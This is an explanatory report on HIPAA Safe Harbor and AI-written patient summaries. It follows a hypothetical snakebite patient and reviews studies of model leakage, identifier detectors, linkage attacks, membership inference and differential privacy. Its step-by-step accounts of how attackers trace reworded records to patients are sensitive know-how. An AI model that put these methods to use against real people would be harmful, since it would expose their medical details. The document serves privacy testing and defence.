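"Early spring" doesn't meet the Safe Harbor standard, because HHS doesn't allow the day, the month or any other information more specific than the year of an event, and a season is more specific than a year. The model's paraphrase also omits the year, which Safe Harbor permits.

"A small West Texas town" probably fails as well, because the rule covers "all geographic subdivisions smaller than a State" and West Texas is only part of Texas. A hospital could reply that West Texas has no official boundary, unlike the cities, counties and ZIP codes that the rule gives as examples. It could also point out that the rule allows the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Marfa's first three digits are 798, which isn't among the 17 restricted codes that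 HHS lists from the 2000 census. If the area still has more than 20,000 people in current census data, the hospital could publish "798", which locates Maria at least as closely as "West Texas" does.

That argument shows that the rule is a little arbitrary, but the hospital probably still can't keep the phrase. The exception applies only to ZIP codes, not to populous regions in general. The guidance doesn't discuss informal regions, so "Texas" is safer. The hospital could probably keep "a small town in Texas", since that describes a kind of place and Texas has many small towns.

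The job, the disease and the snakebite aren't in any of the first 17 categories, so they fail only if the catch-all covers them. HHS says the catch-all covers unique features that could identify a particular person, and gives the example of "current President of State University", an occupation only one person holds at a time. Thousands of people drive school buses in Texas, so Maria's occupation isn't unique, and neither is Fabry disease or a snakebite. "The only school bus driver in town" would be covered if the summary also gave enough information to work out the town.

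All three details together may well be unique to Maria, but it is less clear whether the catch-all covers combinations. The catch-all refers to a unique "characteristic", in the singular, while the separate clause on actual knowledge refers to information that someone could use "alone or in combination". Combinations therefore fit more naturally under actual knowledge. But HHS also describes an identifying characteristic as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification, which is broad enough to include a combination.

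The catch-all applies whether or not the hospital has noticed the problem, so on the broad reading, a hospital that released an identifying combination would have failed Safe Harbor even if nobody there had realised. It would have failed on the narrow reading only if it knew the combination could identify the patient.

On the narrow reading, this version passes the list:

> A 47-year-old woman from Texas who drives a school bus and has Fabry disease came to hospital with a rattlesnake bite in 2026.

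It gives her exact age, the year and the type of snake, all of which the paraphrase left out. Telling a model to be less specific is therefore not enough to meet Safe Harbor, and a hospital has to tell it which details the rule restricts and to what extent, then check that the model complied.

### What counts as actual knowledge

The new version must still meet the second condition. HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. It gives four examples of hospitals that would fail:

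- The record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, and the hospital knows this.
- The hospital plans to give the data to a researcher on its own staff. It knows that a relative of the researcher is in the data, and that the researcher would recognise the relative's unusual series of operations.
- A patient gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, and the hospital knows that the press reported it.
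- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or an algorithm that can identify the patients.

The birth example is closest to Maria's case. If a West Texas newspaper reported that a rattlesnake had bitten a school bus driver, and the hospital knew about the story, it would have trouble claiming Safe Harbor for the new version. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the guidance the same way in *Escaping HIPAA*, noting that knowledge of news coverage can make a record fail Safe Harbor. If there was no story, the hospital's position is better, because a stranger has no obvious public list of Texans with Fabry disease to search.

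HHS doesn't explain whose knowledge counts as the hospital's. A nurse on Maria's ward may have read a story that the office approving the release never saw. The office should probably ask the staff who treated her, since it would be awkward for the hospital to claim later that it didn't know about a story many people on the ward were discussing.

Knowing about re-identification research does not by itself count as actual knowledge. A privacy officer who has read that Sweeney matched 35 of 81 newspaper reports to hospital records can still use Safe Harbor. HHS reasons that knowing a method exists is different from knowing that someone would use it on particular data. The department also wanted Safe Harbor to be a simple test, so it doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

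The second reason was easier to defend in 2012, before anyone could paste a summary into a chatbot and ask it to search the news. A hospital that knows chatbots can do this probably doesn't have "actual knowledge" under the current guidance, because knowing about a technology in general is closer to having read a study than to hearing that a particular recipient can identify its patients.

If the privacy officer tests Maria's summary by giving it to a chatbot and the chatbot finds her, the hospital then knows that the information can identify her. This creates a bad incentive, since a hospital can avoid that knowledge by never testing its summaries. HHS limits the problem somewhat by saying, in its first three examples, that the hospital "must have concluded" that someone could identify the patient. A hospital therefore can't avoid this knowledge by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

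A hospital that does recognise a problem can remove the detail that causes it. In the university president example, HHS expects a "good faith effort" to remove the occupation field. A summary has no such field, and its text may reveal the job in several places. Even without the words "school bus driver", a sentence saying that Maria shouldn't return to her morning route until the children are back from spring break would reveal her work and roughly when she was bitten.

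### How often models leave identifying details in summaries

Hughes, Aletras and Ma (2025), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, measured how well language models leave out identifying details when asked to. The researchers needed notes that contained such details, which hospitals rarely share. They took de-identified discharge records from MIMIC, generated a fictional name, age, gender, race, birth date and address for each patient, and used GPT-4o to work these details into the notes. They did the same with a set of refugee court cases.

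They tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen. Each model wrote summaries in six ways:

- from a plain request, with no mention of privacy;
- from a request that listed the details to leave out;
- from the same request with some example summaries;
- by anonymising the note first and then summarising it;
- by summarising the note first and then anonymising the summary;
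- by answering questions about which identifying details the note contained, and then summarising without them.

For comparison, two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 of the medical notes. Each took half and checked the other's work. The table shows how often each type of detail leaked from those notes into the summaries:

| Writer | Date | Gender | Location | Name | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
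| Doctors | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 12.4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2% | 16.3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 26.4% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The gender column has the largest numbers but matters least for Safe Harbor, which doesn't list gender or race. Most of the gender leaks were pronouns, and even the doctors left some in. The instructions to the models were also stricter than the rule in prohibiting every age, years as well as months, and the names of states. Some of GPT-4o's location leaks might therefore be lawful if they named only a state, but any that named a town would not be.

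The location figures also need some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. Llama's location rate is 12% in the text but 1% in the table. The text also describes GPT-4o as still prone to leaking names, but its rate for names in the table is zero. The safest conclusion is that the doctors leaked nothing on the Safe Harbor list in these five columns, and that each of the three models leaked something that might be on it.

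Summarising first and anonymising afterwards was particularly effective. With that method, DeepSeek-Chat leaked about 2% of the private words in both the medical and the legal documents. Asking a model to think through the identifying details before writing worked less well, and the smaller Llama model's leak rate was more than 15 percentage points higher than when it anonymised last.

Hughes and colleagues didn't test why the order matters, but one plausible reason is that a model has far fewer identifying details to find in a summary than in a full note. The average medical note in their data had 1,778 words and 61 identifying details, while the average reference summary had 375 words and 8 details. A model that anonymises the summary is also working on the text that the hospital will release, so it can catch a detail that the summarising step has put back in.

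In the paper, DeepSeek-Chat summarised a court case and added a note about what it had removed. The note included the person's first name and their age, 94. A version of Llama that the researchers had trained further on private summaries produced part of a hospital record, with a full name, a unit number and exact dates. The researchers couldn't find that record in their training data and suspected that it was either fabricated or came from the model's earlier training. A hospital should therefore check everything the model returns, including any notes before or after the summary.

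That extra training did help overall. When reviewers compared 100 pairs of summaries from DeepSeek-Chat and the specially trained Llama, they found details from the source in only five, all by Llama. They disagreed about some cases. One reviewer thought mentioning the illnesses of a patient's mother and father was a leak, because the combination could make the family easier to identify. Safe Harbor doesn't list a relative's diagnosis, so it would again have to be judged under the catch-all or the actual knowledge provision.

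### Identifiers that software and human annotators both miss

The models in that experiment are now old. Newer tests mostly measure how many identifiers a tool can find in the original notes, which is a simpler task. The results are still useful to a hospital that wants to remove identifiers from a record before summarising it, or to run a detector over the finished summary.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 children's cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 best balanced finding identifiers with leaving other text alone. Its recall, the share of identifiers it found, was 96.0%. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 98.3%, but it also removed 2,264 items that the annotators hadn't marked.

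Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, built a more varied test from 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 identifiers. They also trained a small model that a hospital can run on an ordinary workstation, so that no patient data has to leave the building. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, compared several kinds of tool on MIMIC notes with invented identifiers. The results were:

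| Study | Tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% |
| | OpenMed PII, a specialised detector | 80.1% |
| | Stanford TiDE, without its usual list of patients' details | 75.9% |
| Posada and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90%, averaged over nine categories |
| | Small local model | 88% of all identifiers; 81% averaged over nine categories |
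| Zambare and colleagues | BERT, a small language model trained for the task | 99% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 97% |
| | Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft | 91% |
| | pyDeid, a rule-based tool | 68% |

The studies used different notes and definitions, so readers can't use the table to rank tools from different studies against each other. Posada and colleagues, for instance, counted doctors' names and all ages as identifiers, although Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep doctors' names and ages up to 89.

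The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of identifier. In the Stanford notes, one of the language models found 97% of dates, but none of the four found more than 66% of locations. The small local model found 55%. The models missed locations even though the place names in these notes still appear in their original form. Location is also one of the categories that Maria's paraphrase got wrong.

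A detector's performance can also depend on the patient's background. In the experiment by Zambare and colleagues, the BERT model found 99% of American identifiers. When the researchers replaced these with identifiers from five other languages but left the rest of the notes in English, it found between 75% and 83%, including 77% for Spanish. Llama 3.3 70B found at least 95%, although it also removed more harmless text. Adding identifiers from several languages to BERT's training raised its recall above 99% for all five. A hospital near the Mexican border should therefore test its detector on names and addresses like those of its own patients before trusting a published score.

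The published scores may also be too high because researchers measure recall against annotations made by people, who can miss identifiers. Palacios and colleagues noticed that the models removed 414 items the annotators hadn't marked. Many were terms that mainly local staff would recognise, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the Mark Wallace Tower, and codes for particular operating rooms. An expert reviewed 49 occurrences and judged every one to be PHI.

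The researchers then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreements, which added 227 identifiers. Sonnet 4.6, working from instructions based on the standard HIPAA categories, scored 97.2% on those notes against the original key and 84.7% against the corrected one. The model had missed many of the same identifiers as the annotators, so those misses didn't count as errors under the original key.

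We can't assume the same drop for all medical notes, because the researchers chose the ten notes with the largest discrepancies and took the added items from the models' own output. It is also legally unclear whether Safe Harbor covers these items. Palacios and colleagues place them under the catch-all, but an abbreviation for a hospital that treats thousands of children isn't unique to any one child. The researchers' expanded instructions also included the names of hospital staff, which the guidance doesn't require hospitals to remove.

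The better argument is that a hospital's name can disclose a place. Someone who knows that "TCH" is in Houston learns the city where the patient was treated, and often roughly where the patient lives. The researchers labelled 209 of the 227 additions as geographic data. If Maria's summary named the clinic in Marfa where an ambulance had taken her, deleting "Marfa" from the rest of the text would do very little to hide the town.

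When the researchers added the hospital's own abbreviations, buildings and phone formats to the instructions, Sonnet 4.6 found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had previously missed. Its recall on the corrected notes rose to 98.0%. The researchers wrote these instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on new notes. They also tried 14 arrangements in which models checked each other's work or voted, and none did better overall than a single model with good instructions. A hospital would therefore do better to spend its time listing its local names than adding more models to check the work.

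### How a small error rate affects many summaries

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove the identifiers in each text and sets no acceptable percentage of misses, so a recall of 98% does not show that the texts comply. The relevant measure is how many texts still contain at least one identifier.

Suppose a tool finds each identifier with probability r (its recall), and its errors are independent. It then finds all n identifiers in a text with probability rⁿ and misses at least one with probability 1 − rⁿ. With 20 identifiers and 98% recall, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Raising recall to 99.5% reduces that chance to about 10%, and reducing it to 1% would require recall of about 99.95%.

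The number of identifiers matters as much as the recall. This table adds two values of n, 8 and 53. The reference summaries that Hughes and colleagues used averaged 8 details, and the Texas notes averaged 53 identifiers.

| Recall | 8 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 53 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 28% | 56% | 89% |
| 98% | 15% | 33% | 66% |
| 99.5% | 4% | 10% | 23% |

If the summariser has already left out most of the identifiers, the comparison between 8 and 53 is another reason to remove the rest after the summary is written.

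Real errors aren't independent. A tool that doesn't recognise "TCH" will miss it every time, so its errors cluster in the notes that use the abbreviation. For the same overall recall, clustered errors affect fewer notes, with more misses in each, so the table's percentages are probably somewhat too high for a typical collection.

Shared errors also make a second tool less useful. If two tools each missed 2% of identifiers independently, together they would miss only 0.04%, and fewer than 1% of texts with 20 identifiers would still contain one. But Palacios and colleagues found that the four leading models in their test shared about a fifth of their misses. If two tools shared a fifth of theirs, together they would miss 0.4% of identifiers, and about 8% of the texts would still contain one. A second tool is still worth having, since the figure with one tool is 33%, but a person would still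 need to read the result.

Replacing names with realistic false ones lowers the practical risk but doesn't change this calculation for Safe Harbor, because any real name the tool missed is still in the text.

### Finding identifiers in new words

These recall figures have another weakness when a hospital applies them to summaries. Palacios and colleagues counted an identifier as removed if its exact text no longer appeared in the output, which is reasonable for a tool that only deletes words. But the same scoring would count "3 March" and "Marfa" as removed if a paraphrase replaced them with "early spring" and "a small West Texas town", so Maria's paraphrase would score 100% even though it fails Safe Harbor.

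A detector that looks for familiar kinds of identifier could miss these phrases too. Hughes and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Presidio both missed pronouns that revealed a patient's gender, even though GPT-4o's instructions mentioned pronouns. Safe Harbor doesn't require removing pronouns, but the example shows that a model can miss an ordinary word it was instructed to find.

A more reliable method is to compare the summary with its source. The hospital first lists every name, place, date and number in the original record, then looks for anything in the summary that came from each one, and asks whether it is more specific than the rule allows. For Maria, the check would look like this:

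| In the record | In the paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez | nothing | passes |
| 47 | "in her forties" | passes; 47 could stay |
| Marfa, Texas | "a small West Texas town" | change to "Texas" |
| 3 March 2026 | "early spring" | change to "2026" |
| School bus driver, rattlesnake bite, Fabry disease | job and disease unchanged, "snakebite" | not on the list; check for publicity and other actual knowledge |

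Software can do the first four rows, or at least draft them for someone to review. The last row needs a person who knows something about the patient and the town.

The extra reading may be practical because summaries are short. Zambare and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of people de-identifying 250 to 350 words a minute. At that speed, a 375-word summary would take about 1 to 1.5 minutes, compared with five to seven minutes for a full note of 1,778 words. Reading 10,000 summaries would take roughly 180 to 250 hours, and comparing each one with its source would take longer. A hospital could reasonably check a few hundred summaries this way. For a collection large enough to train a commercial model, it would probably have to check a sample and accept that some of the rest contain identifiers, which Safe Harbor doesn't allow.

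## Testing whether a reworded record can be traced to its patient

A summary can meet every requirement on the Safe Harbor list and still describe a recognisable person. It can also break the rule with a phrase like "early spring", which may be little help to a stranger looking for Maria Lopez. To find out how easily a summary can be traced to its patient, someone has to try to trace it.

Researchers have run several linkage tests, which try to trace reworded records to their patients, with success rates ranging from one-third of 1% to 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the testers assumed an attacker would already know.

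### How a linkage test works

An attacker may know a person and look for their record. Suppose a hospital has released 10,000 anonymous summaries, and a colleague of Maria's searches them for a school bus driver with a snakebite. If the colleague finds Maria's summary, they learn that she has Fabry disease. An attacker may also start with a summary and try to identify the patient, for example by checking Maria's summary against a list of Texas patients.

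Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, built a test of the first kind. It works like this:

1. A language model breaks each original record into single facts, such as "the patient drives a school bus".
2. The tester picks three of those facts at random to stand for what the attacker knows, and rewords them, because an attacker is unlikely to know the hospital's exact phrases.
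3. The model breaks each sanitised record into facts in the same way.
4. For each of the three known facts, a search program finds the sanitised fact closest to it in meaning.
5. Each match counts as a vote for the record it came from, and the record with the most votes wins.
6. A language model compares the winning record with the original, fact by fact, to measure how much the attacker could learn.

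The search in step 4 compares sentences by meaning, so it can match them even when they use different words. The program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and it has been trained to give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. "Bitten by a rattlesnake" and "treated for a snakebite" should therefore get similar numbers.

The test gives two results. The linkage rate is the share of cases in which the winning record belongs to the person. The meaning distance runs from 0, if the attacker could learn everything in the original, to 1, if the attacker could learn nothing. Three of the researchers graded 580 facts by hand to check the model's grading, and their grades correlated closely with the model's (above 0.9).

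### Why shared words are a poor measure

Many earlier evaluations measured privacy by counting the words shared by the original and sanitised texts. A standard score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It doubles the length of that series and divides by the total length of the two texts.

Maria's original line has 20 words and the paraphrase has 25. The longest shared series is "school bus driver from Texas has Fabry disease", which has eight words. The score is 2 × 8 / 45, or 0.36, so the word distance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The eight shared words include her job, her state and her rare disease, even though that distance looks like reasonable protection. The snakebite doesn't count as shared, because "snakebite" and "rattlesnake bite" are different words.

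A more thorough rewrite scores even better:

> Doctors gave antivenom to a Texan who takes children to class by bus and whose body makes too little alpha-galactosidase.

The word distance is now about 0.95, but anyone who looks up the enzyme will find Fabry disease, and the rest of the sentence is clear as written. Paraphrasing changes words while trying to keep the meaning, so a measure based on words will nearly always overstate how well it protects privacy.

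### Results on exam questions

Xin and colleagues ran their test on MedQA, a collection of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question starts with a description of an invented patient, which the researchers treated as the private record. GPT-4o produced the paraphrased version by removing or generalising personal details and then rewording the result.

They compared this with several other methods, including a commercial Microsoft tool that masks identifiers. In another method, iterative anonymisation, a model guesses personal attributes from the text and then edits the text to prevent the guess, and does this three times. They also measured how useful the sanitised descriptions were by having a language model answer the exam questions from them.

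| Version of the record | Word distance | Meaning distance | Linked from three random facts | Exam answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.71 | 0.15 | 92% | 69% |
| Identifiers masked by the Microsoft tool | 0.73 | 0.26 | 79% | 67% |
| Sanitised and paraphrased | 0.83 | 0.33 | 70% | 67% |
| Iterative anonymisation | 0.81 | 0.53 | 54% | 62% |

Paraphrasing stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that worked on the original records. It looks like the safest method in the table when measured by word distance (0.83), but it is well behind iterative anonymisation when measured by meaning distance (0.33).

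The 0.83 somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Even the untouched records scored 0.71, which can't mean that 71% of their contents were hidden. The word-based score also depended on finding the record by shared words, which probably often returned the wrong one. When the researchers used a better keyword search, the score fell to 0.28 for the untouched records and 0.66 for the paraphrased ones. The 0.66 is still twice the meaning distance, and the gap between the two measures was larger for paraphrasing than for any other method they tried.

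The protection was also uneven, which the average does not show. Xin and colleagues read the records with the highest privacy scores and found that the search had missed them. Rewording may have hidden very little about a patient whose record the search did find.

An attacker wouldn't need sophisticated software. A plain keyword search using all three facts together linked 61% of the paraphrased records to their patients, compared with 66% of the unaltered ones.

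Which facts the attacker knew made more difference. The descriptions usually open with age, sex and the main complaint, and often end with laboratory results. An attacker who knew the first three facts could link 61% of the paraphrased records, while one who knew the last three could link 80%. The researchers suspect that language models are better at blurring familiar personal details such as age. A neighbour is likely to know the opening facts, and an insurer or a laboratory the closing ones, so paraphrasing gave patients less protection against those with more medical information.

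None of these percentages is an estimate for hospital records. Exam writers choose each detail to point towards one answer, so their cases may be more distinctive than ordinary admissions and therefore easier to link. But a real chart contains many more facts, including the family and work details that an exam question leaves out. The attacker's three facts came from the record itself, so they were always accurate and, at least before sanitising, always present. In practice, a neighbour may have the wrong month, or may not know whether the hospital released a summary of Maria's stay.

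Some evidence, though not from medical records, suggests that the pattern isn't limited to exams. The researchers repeated the test on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and linked 74% of the paraphrased conversations, compared with 97% of the untouched ones.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Xin and colleagues also tested text protected by differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect a program's output, usually by adding random noise during training. The parameter ε sets the limit. Roughly, adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any particular output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε protects more.

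They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the exam cases and had it write synthetic ones:

| Synthetic text | Meaning distance | Exam answers correct | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 61% | 3.48 |
| ε = 1,024 | 0.90 | 42% | 2.23 |
| ε = 64 | 0.91 | 42% | 2.14 |
| ε = 3 | 0.92 | 41% | 2.04 |

With no patient description at all, the model answered 44% of the questions correctly, slightly more than with the protected text. In one example, a man was described as "in good general health" with a normal examination, but also as having tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen.

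Oddly, ε = 1,024 worked nearly as well as ε = 3. The factor e^ε is about 20 at ε = 3, which is a real limit, but at ε = 1,024 it has 445 digits, which is too large to guarantee any useful protection. The protection at that setting probably came from the noise damaging the writing, and a better model might write more sensibly and reveal more.

Rewriting an existing note under differential privacy can distort it too. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using an invented note, in which a method that altered the whole text changed hypertension to diabetes and chest tightness to neck pain. The paper's own method changes only the phrases that might indirectly identify someone, so it preserves much more of the medical content. But its privacy guarantee covers only those phrases, so a rare diagnosis elsewhere in the note has no mathematical protection.

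### Tests on real hospital notes

Jiang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from the record to the person. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained a small language model to infer six attributes from what was left:

- sex;
- borough, or "other";
- the year of the note;
- the month of the note;
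- whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median;
- whether the patient had public or private insurance.

The researchers tried the attack on about 17,000 patients whose notes the model hadn't seen. For each one, they found everybody on the patient list who matched the model's predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success is the probability that the matching group contains the right patient, divided by the size of the group. For example, if the group contained the right patient half the time and had 147 people in it, the chance would be 0.5 ÷ 147, or 0.34%.

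That was the highest rate in any setting tested. Guessing the most common value of each attribute reached 0.0091% at best. The model did about 37 times better, but it still picked the wrong person more than 99% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues put more weight on a second result, which was how well the model predicted a patient's borough. The model's AUC, a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 82.78 on the original notes and 78.35 on the redacted ones. The researchers conclude that most of the risk comes from material that Safe Harbor allows hospitals to keep.

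A less alarming interpretation of these results is possible. A score of 82.78 on notes with every identifier still in place is not very high, which suggests that many notes didn't state the patient's address where the model could use it. If so, redaction had little to remove. The score from the diagnosis alone was only 58.57, fairly close to chance, so a brief summary that kept only the diagnosis might reveal much less about where a patient lives.

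### How much the NYU result depends on its assumptions

The attacker in this experiment has a complete list of the hospital's patients, including the month of their notes and their type of insurance. Voter lists don't contain those details, but an insurer, a hospital employee or a criminal who had stolen a billing file might have them. The attacker also needs notes whose attributes are already known to train the model, although it did better than chance on all six attributes with as few as 1,000 notes.

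The researchers chose the attributes to approximate Sweeney's combination of sex, birth date and ZIP code, using the date of the note in place of the date of birth. The note's date is a weak substitute because knowing that Maria was in hospital in March 2026 doesn't reveal when she was born, and is useful only to someone who has a record of hospital visits.

Their estimates for larger populations are also too high. They apply the 0.34% rate, which is about 58 patients on the NYU list, to 278 million Americans in urban areas and get more than 800,000 people at risk. But the rate depends on the length of the list. If n patients share the same six attributes, a random pick is right with probability 1/n for each of them, so the expected number of correct picks for the whole group is one. The attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations, so this attack would make at most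 5,760 correct picks on average from a single list, however many people were on it.

The rate could also rise. Jiang and colleagues rightly call their figure conservative, because a real attacker would do more than pick at random from the final group. For example, an attacker who had narrowed Maria's record to 147 people could look for the one who drives a school bus.

The biggest limitation for a hospital considering AI summaries is that these notes were redacted, not paraphrased. A summary usually drops most of the small clues the model learned from, but it may state outright something that was only implied, as Maria's paraphrase did with her sex.

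### Higher success rates at other hospitals

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, report a much higher figure. They matched notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York, to a database of several thousand patients. Their model found the right patient about 90% of the time when the notes were not redacted. It still identified 9% of the patients after the best of three redaction tools had masked more than a fifth of the text.

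This is partly because of how the researchers chose the notes. When they used the first note for each patient, the model identified only 5%, so they switched to notes that mentioned as many of the database's fields as possible. Those fields included birth dates, street addresses and medical record numbers. The 9% therefore applies to notes with an unusual number of identifiers, tested against an unusually detailed database.

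About half the matches on heavily redacted notes came from quasi-identifiers. In one case, the patient was the only person in the database with a particular combination of age, sex and city of origin. Safe Harbor would have required the hospital to remove the city, so this match shows a failure of the redaction tool as much as a weakness in the rule.

Both experiments used notes that clinicians wrote. *PrivMeSA* studied messages between agents, which are closer to an AI summary because a language model wrote them. The messages concerned real emergency department visits. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the quasi-identifiers from them, and the researchers counted how many of 205,504 patients matched them. When the agent had no special privacy training, ten or fewer patients matched in 74% of cases.

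Tracing the records again depended heavily on the patient list. The researchers had built the cases from this list, the hospital's own database, so it contained the same ages, complaints and vital signs. Someone with the hospital's records can use a patient's pulse of 104 to rule out most of the other patients, but a stranger cannot use it.

| Test on real records | Text | What the attacker has | Result |
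|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Redacted notes | A list of about 17,000 patients with six broad attributes | Right patient 0.34% of the time |
| Morris and colleagues | Redacted notes chosen for their identifiers | Several thousand patients with birth dates, addresses and record numbers | Right patient 9% of the time |
| *PrivMeSA* | Messages written by a model | 205,504 patients with clinical measurements | Ten or fewer candidates in 74% of cases |

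No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary AI summaries of real patients' records can be linked back to those patients. The closest studies use exam cases, redacted notes or messages between agents. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists rated the risk of rewritten case histories, but their ratings don't test whether someone could actually find the patient. A hospital that wants to know how traceable its summaries are will have to test them itself.

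### Tests of whether a record was in the training data

If a vendor trains a model on summaries and releases only the model, an outsider has no summaries to link to patients but may still be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for instance if the vendor trained the model only on summaries for patients with HIV.

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested this with de-identified discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. They trained a model to assign diagnosis codes, then gave an attacker its predictions for various notes. A model's predictions tend to be more confident for notes it was trained on, so the attacker used that confidence to guess which notes had been in the training data.

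An attack's score was its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, so a score of 0 would mean the attack was useless. The highest score was 0.47, which an attacker would get by flagging 70% of the training notes and 23% of the others.

The researchers then extracted key phrases from each real note and asked GPT-3.5 to write a new description containing them in order, which is close to a paraphrase. The attacker, who still had the real notes, scored between 0.32 and 0.35 against a model trained on the rewritten notes, compared with 0.37 against a model trained on the real ones. Rewriting barely weakened the attack, and cutting the number of key phrases from 1,000 to 250 made little further difference.

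This attacker must already have the patient's note, so the attack reveals that the note was in the training data, but not whose note it is. The attacker also needs the model's exact probabilities, and the software that Sarkar and colleagues used simulates something close to the worst case. The result matters mostly to a hospital that wants to let a vendor publish a model trained on notes from a sensitive group of patients. It is weak evidence about whether a stranger could recognise Maria.

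### Why one review finds the risk very low

However, Ford and colleagues, whose review mainly concerns the UK, judge the risk to be very low for notes in a secure research environment.

They compare such an environment to a reference library. Approved researchers sign an agreement, read the data on the custodian's own computers, and can't take copies away. Researchers generally can't bring in another dataset, so the attackers in the New York experiments would have been unable to load their patient lists. Staff also check researchers' results before release.

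Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

1. that the software leaves an identifier in the text;
2. that an attacker recognises it as real, when realistic false names surround it;
3. that an attacker gets access to the text at all.

The best tools have a recall of 97% to 99%, so the first probability is roughly 1% to 3%. The review puts the other two close to zero. If the three were 2%, 1% and 1%, their product would be two in a million.

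That reassurance depends mostly on the third number, the probability of access. If the hospital published the same text on a website, that probability would be 1 and the result would be two in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The first number is also too low for whole documents, because a note may contain dozens of identifiers.

A more serious gap for a case like Maria's is that the model covers only identifiers the software has missed. A reader could recognise a school bus driver with a snakebite even if the software had removed every identifier. Ford and colleagues discuss this route to identification elsewhere in the review, with the example of the patient on the 14th floor, but they leave it out of their estimate and say that nobody can quantify it for free text.

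Ford and colleagues also point out that few attacks are known. An earlier review they cite found only six published attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. Only one of the six used data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of people. Ford and colleagues know of no case in which sharing UK health data led to a patient being re-identified or harmed, and they found no reports of either from MIMIC-III, which has been available to thousands of researchers.

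This counts for something, but not much. A journalist or an employer who recognised someone would have little reason to publish the method, and the patient might never find out. Several of the cited studies also predate language models that can process a million notes overnight. Some of the review's authors work for organisations that hold this kind of data, including Akrivia Health, a company the review presents as an example of good practice. They may still be right about secure environments, which they know better than most people do.

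### How the answer changes with who holds the text

Ford and colleagues describe a vetted researcher in a locked room, while Jiang and colleagues describe someone with a copy of the notes and a list of the patients, so they could both be right about the same text.

Two experiments with court judgments show how much the risk of tracing a document can depend on what the attacker knows. In both, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) tried to match the same documents to 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, as reported in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*. The attacker's top guess was right 5% of the time with only basic information about each case, and 97% of the time with keywords from each case.

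Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, masked personal details in judgments from the same court and had a language model fill them in. The model recovered 15% of the details when given general background material and 57% when it could search the original judgments. Court cases name people and places much more freely than medical records do, so these percentages don't apply to medical records, but there is no obvious reason why background knowledge would help only with legal texts.

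For Maria's paraphrase, four possible readers would have very different chances:

- An approved researcher in a secure environment can read about the snakebite but can't search the news from the same computer or load a list of names. The researcher would probably have to know Maria, or remember the story afterwards.
- Her insurer has her claim for antivenom, her age and the date of admission. It could pick out her summary almost immediately, and might learn about the Fabry disease, which the hospital had no need to mention in the claim.
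- A stranger who finds the summary online has no patient list, and depends on whether a newspaper or a relative wrote about the bite. AI agents that search the web, which *AgentDoxx* (2026) evaluates, make that search much less work.
- A neighbour in Marfa needs no software at all.

The insurer and the neighbour would be able to identify the patient from almost any version of the text that kept the snakebite and the job. Better paraphrasing could make the stranger considerably less likely to identify the patient. For the researcher, the conditions of access matter more than the wording.

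### Designing a test for a hospital's own summaries

A hospital should therefore decide who will receive its summaries before it tests them, and give the tester the information those recipients could realistically obtain. This would be news reports, social media and public registers for a public release, or claims data for a release to an insurer. The tester should take background facts from those sources and not from the summaries, because facts taken from a summary will always match it.

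The tester should choose the number of candidates with the same care. Maria's summary may be much easier to trace to her among 40 snakebite admissions than among all the patients in Texas. If recipients will know that every record in a release comes from a snakebite study, the tester should search only those 40 admissions.

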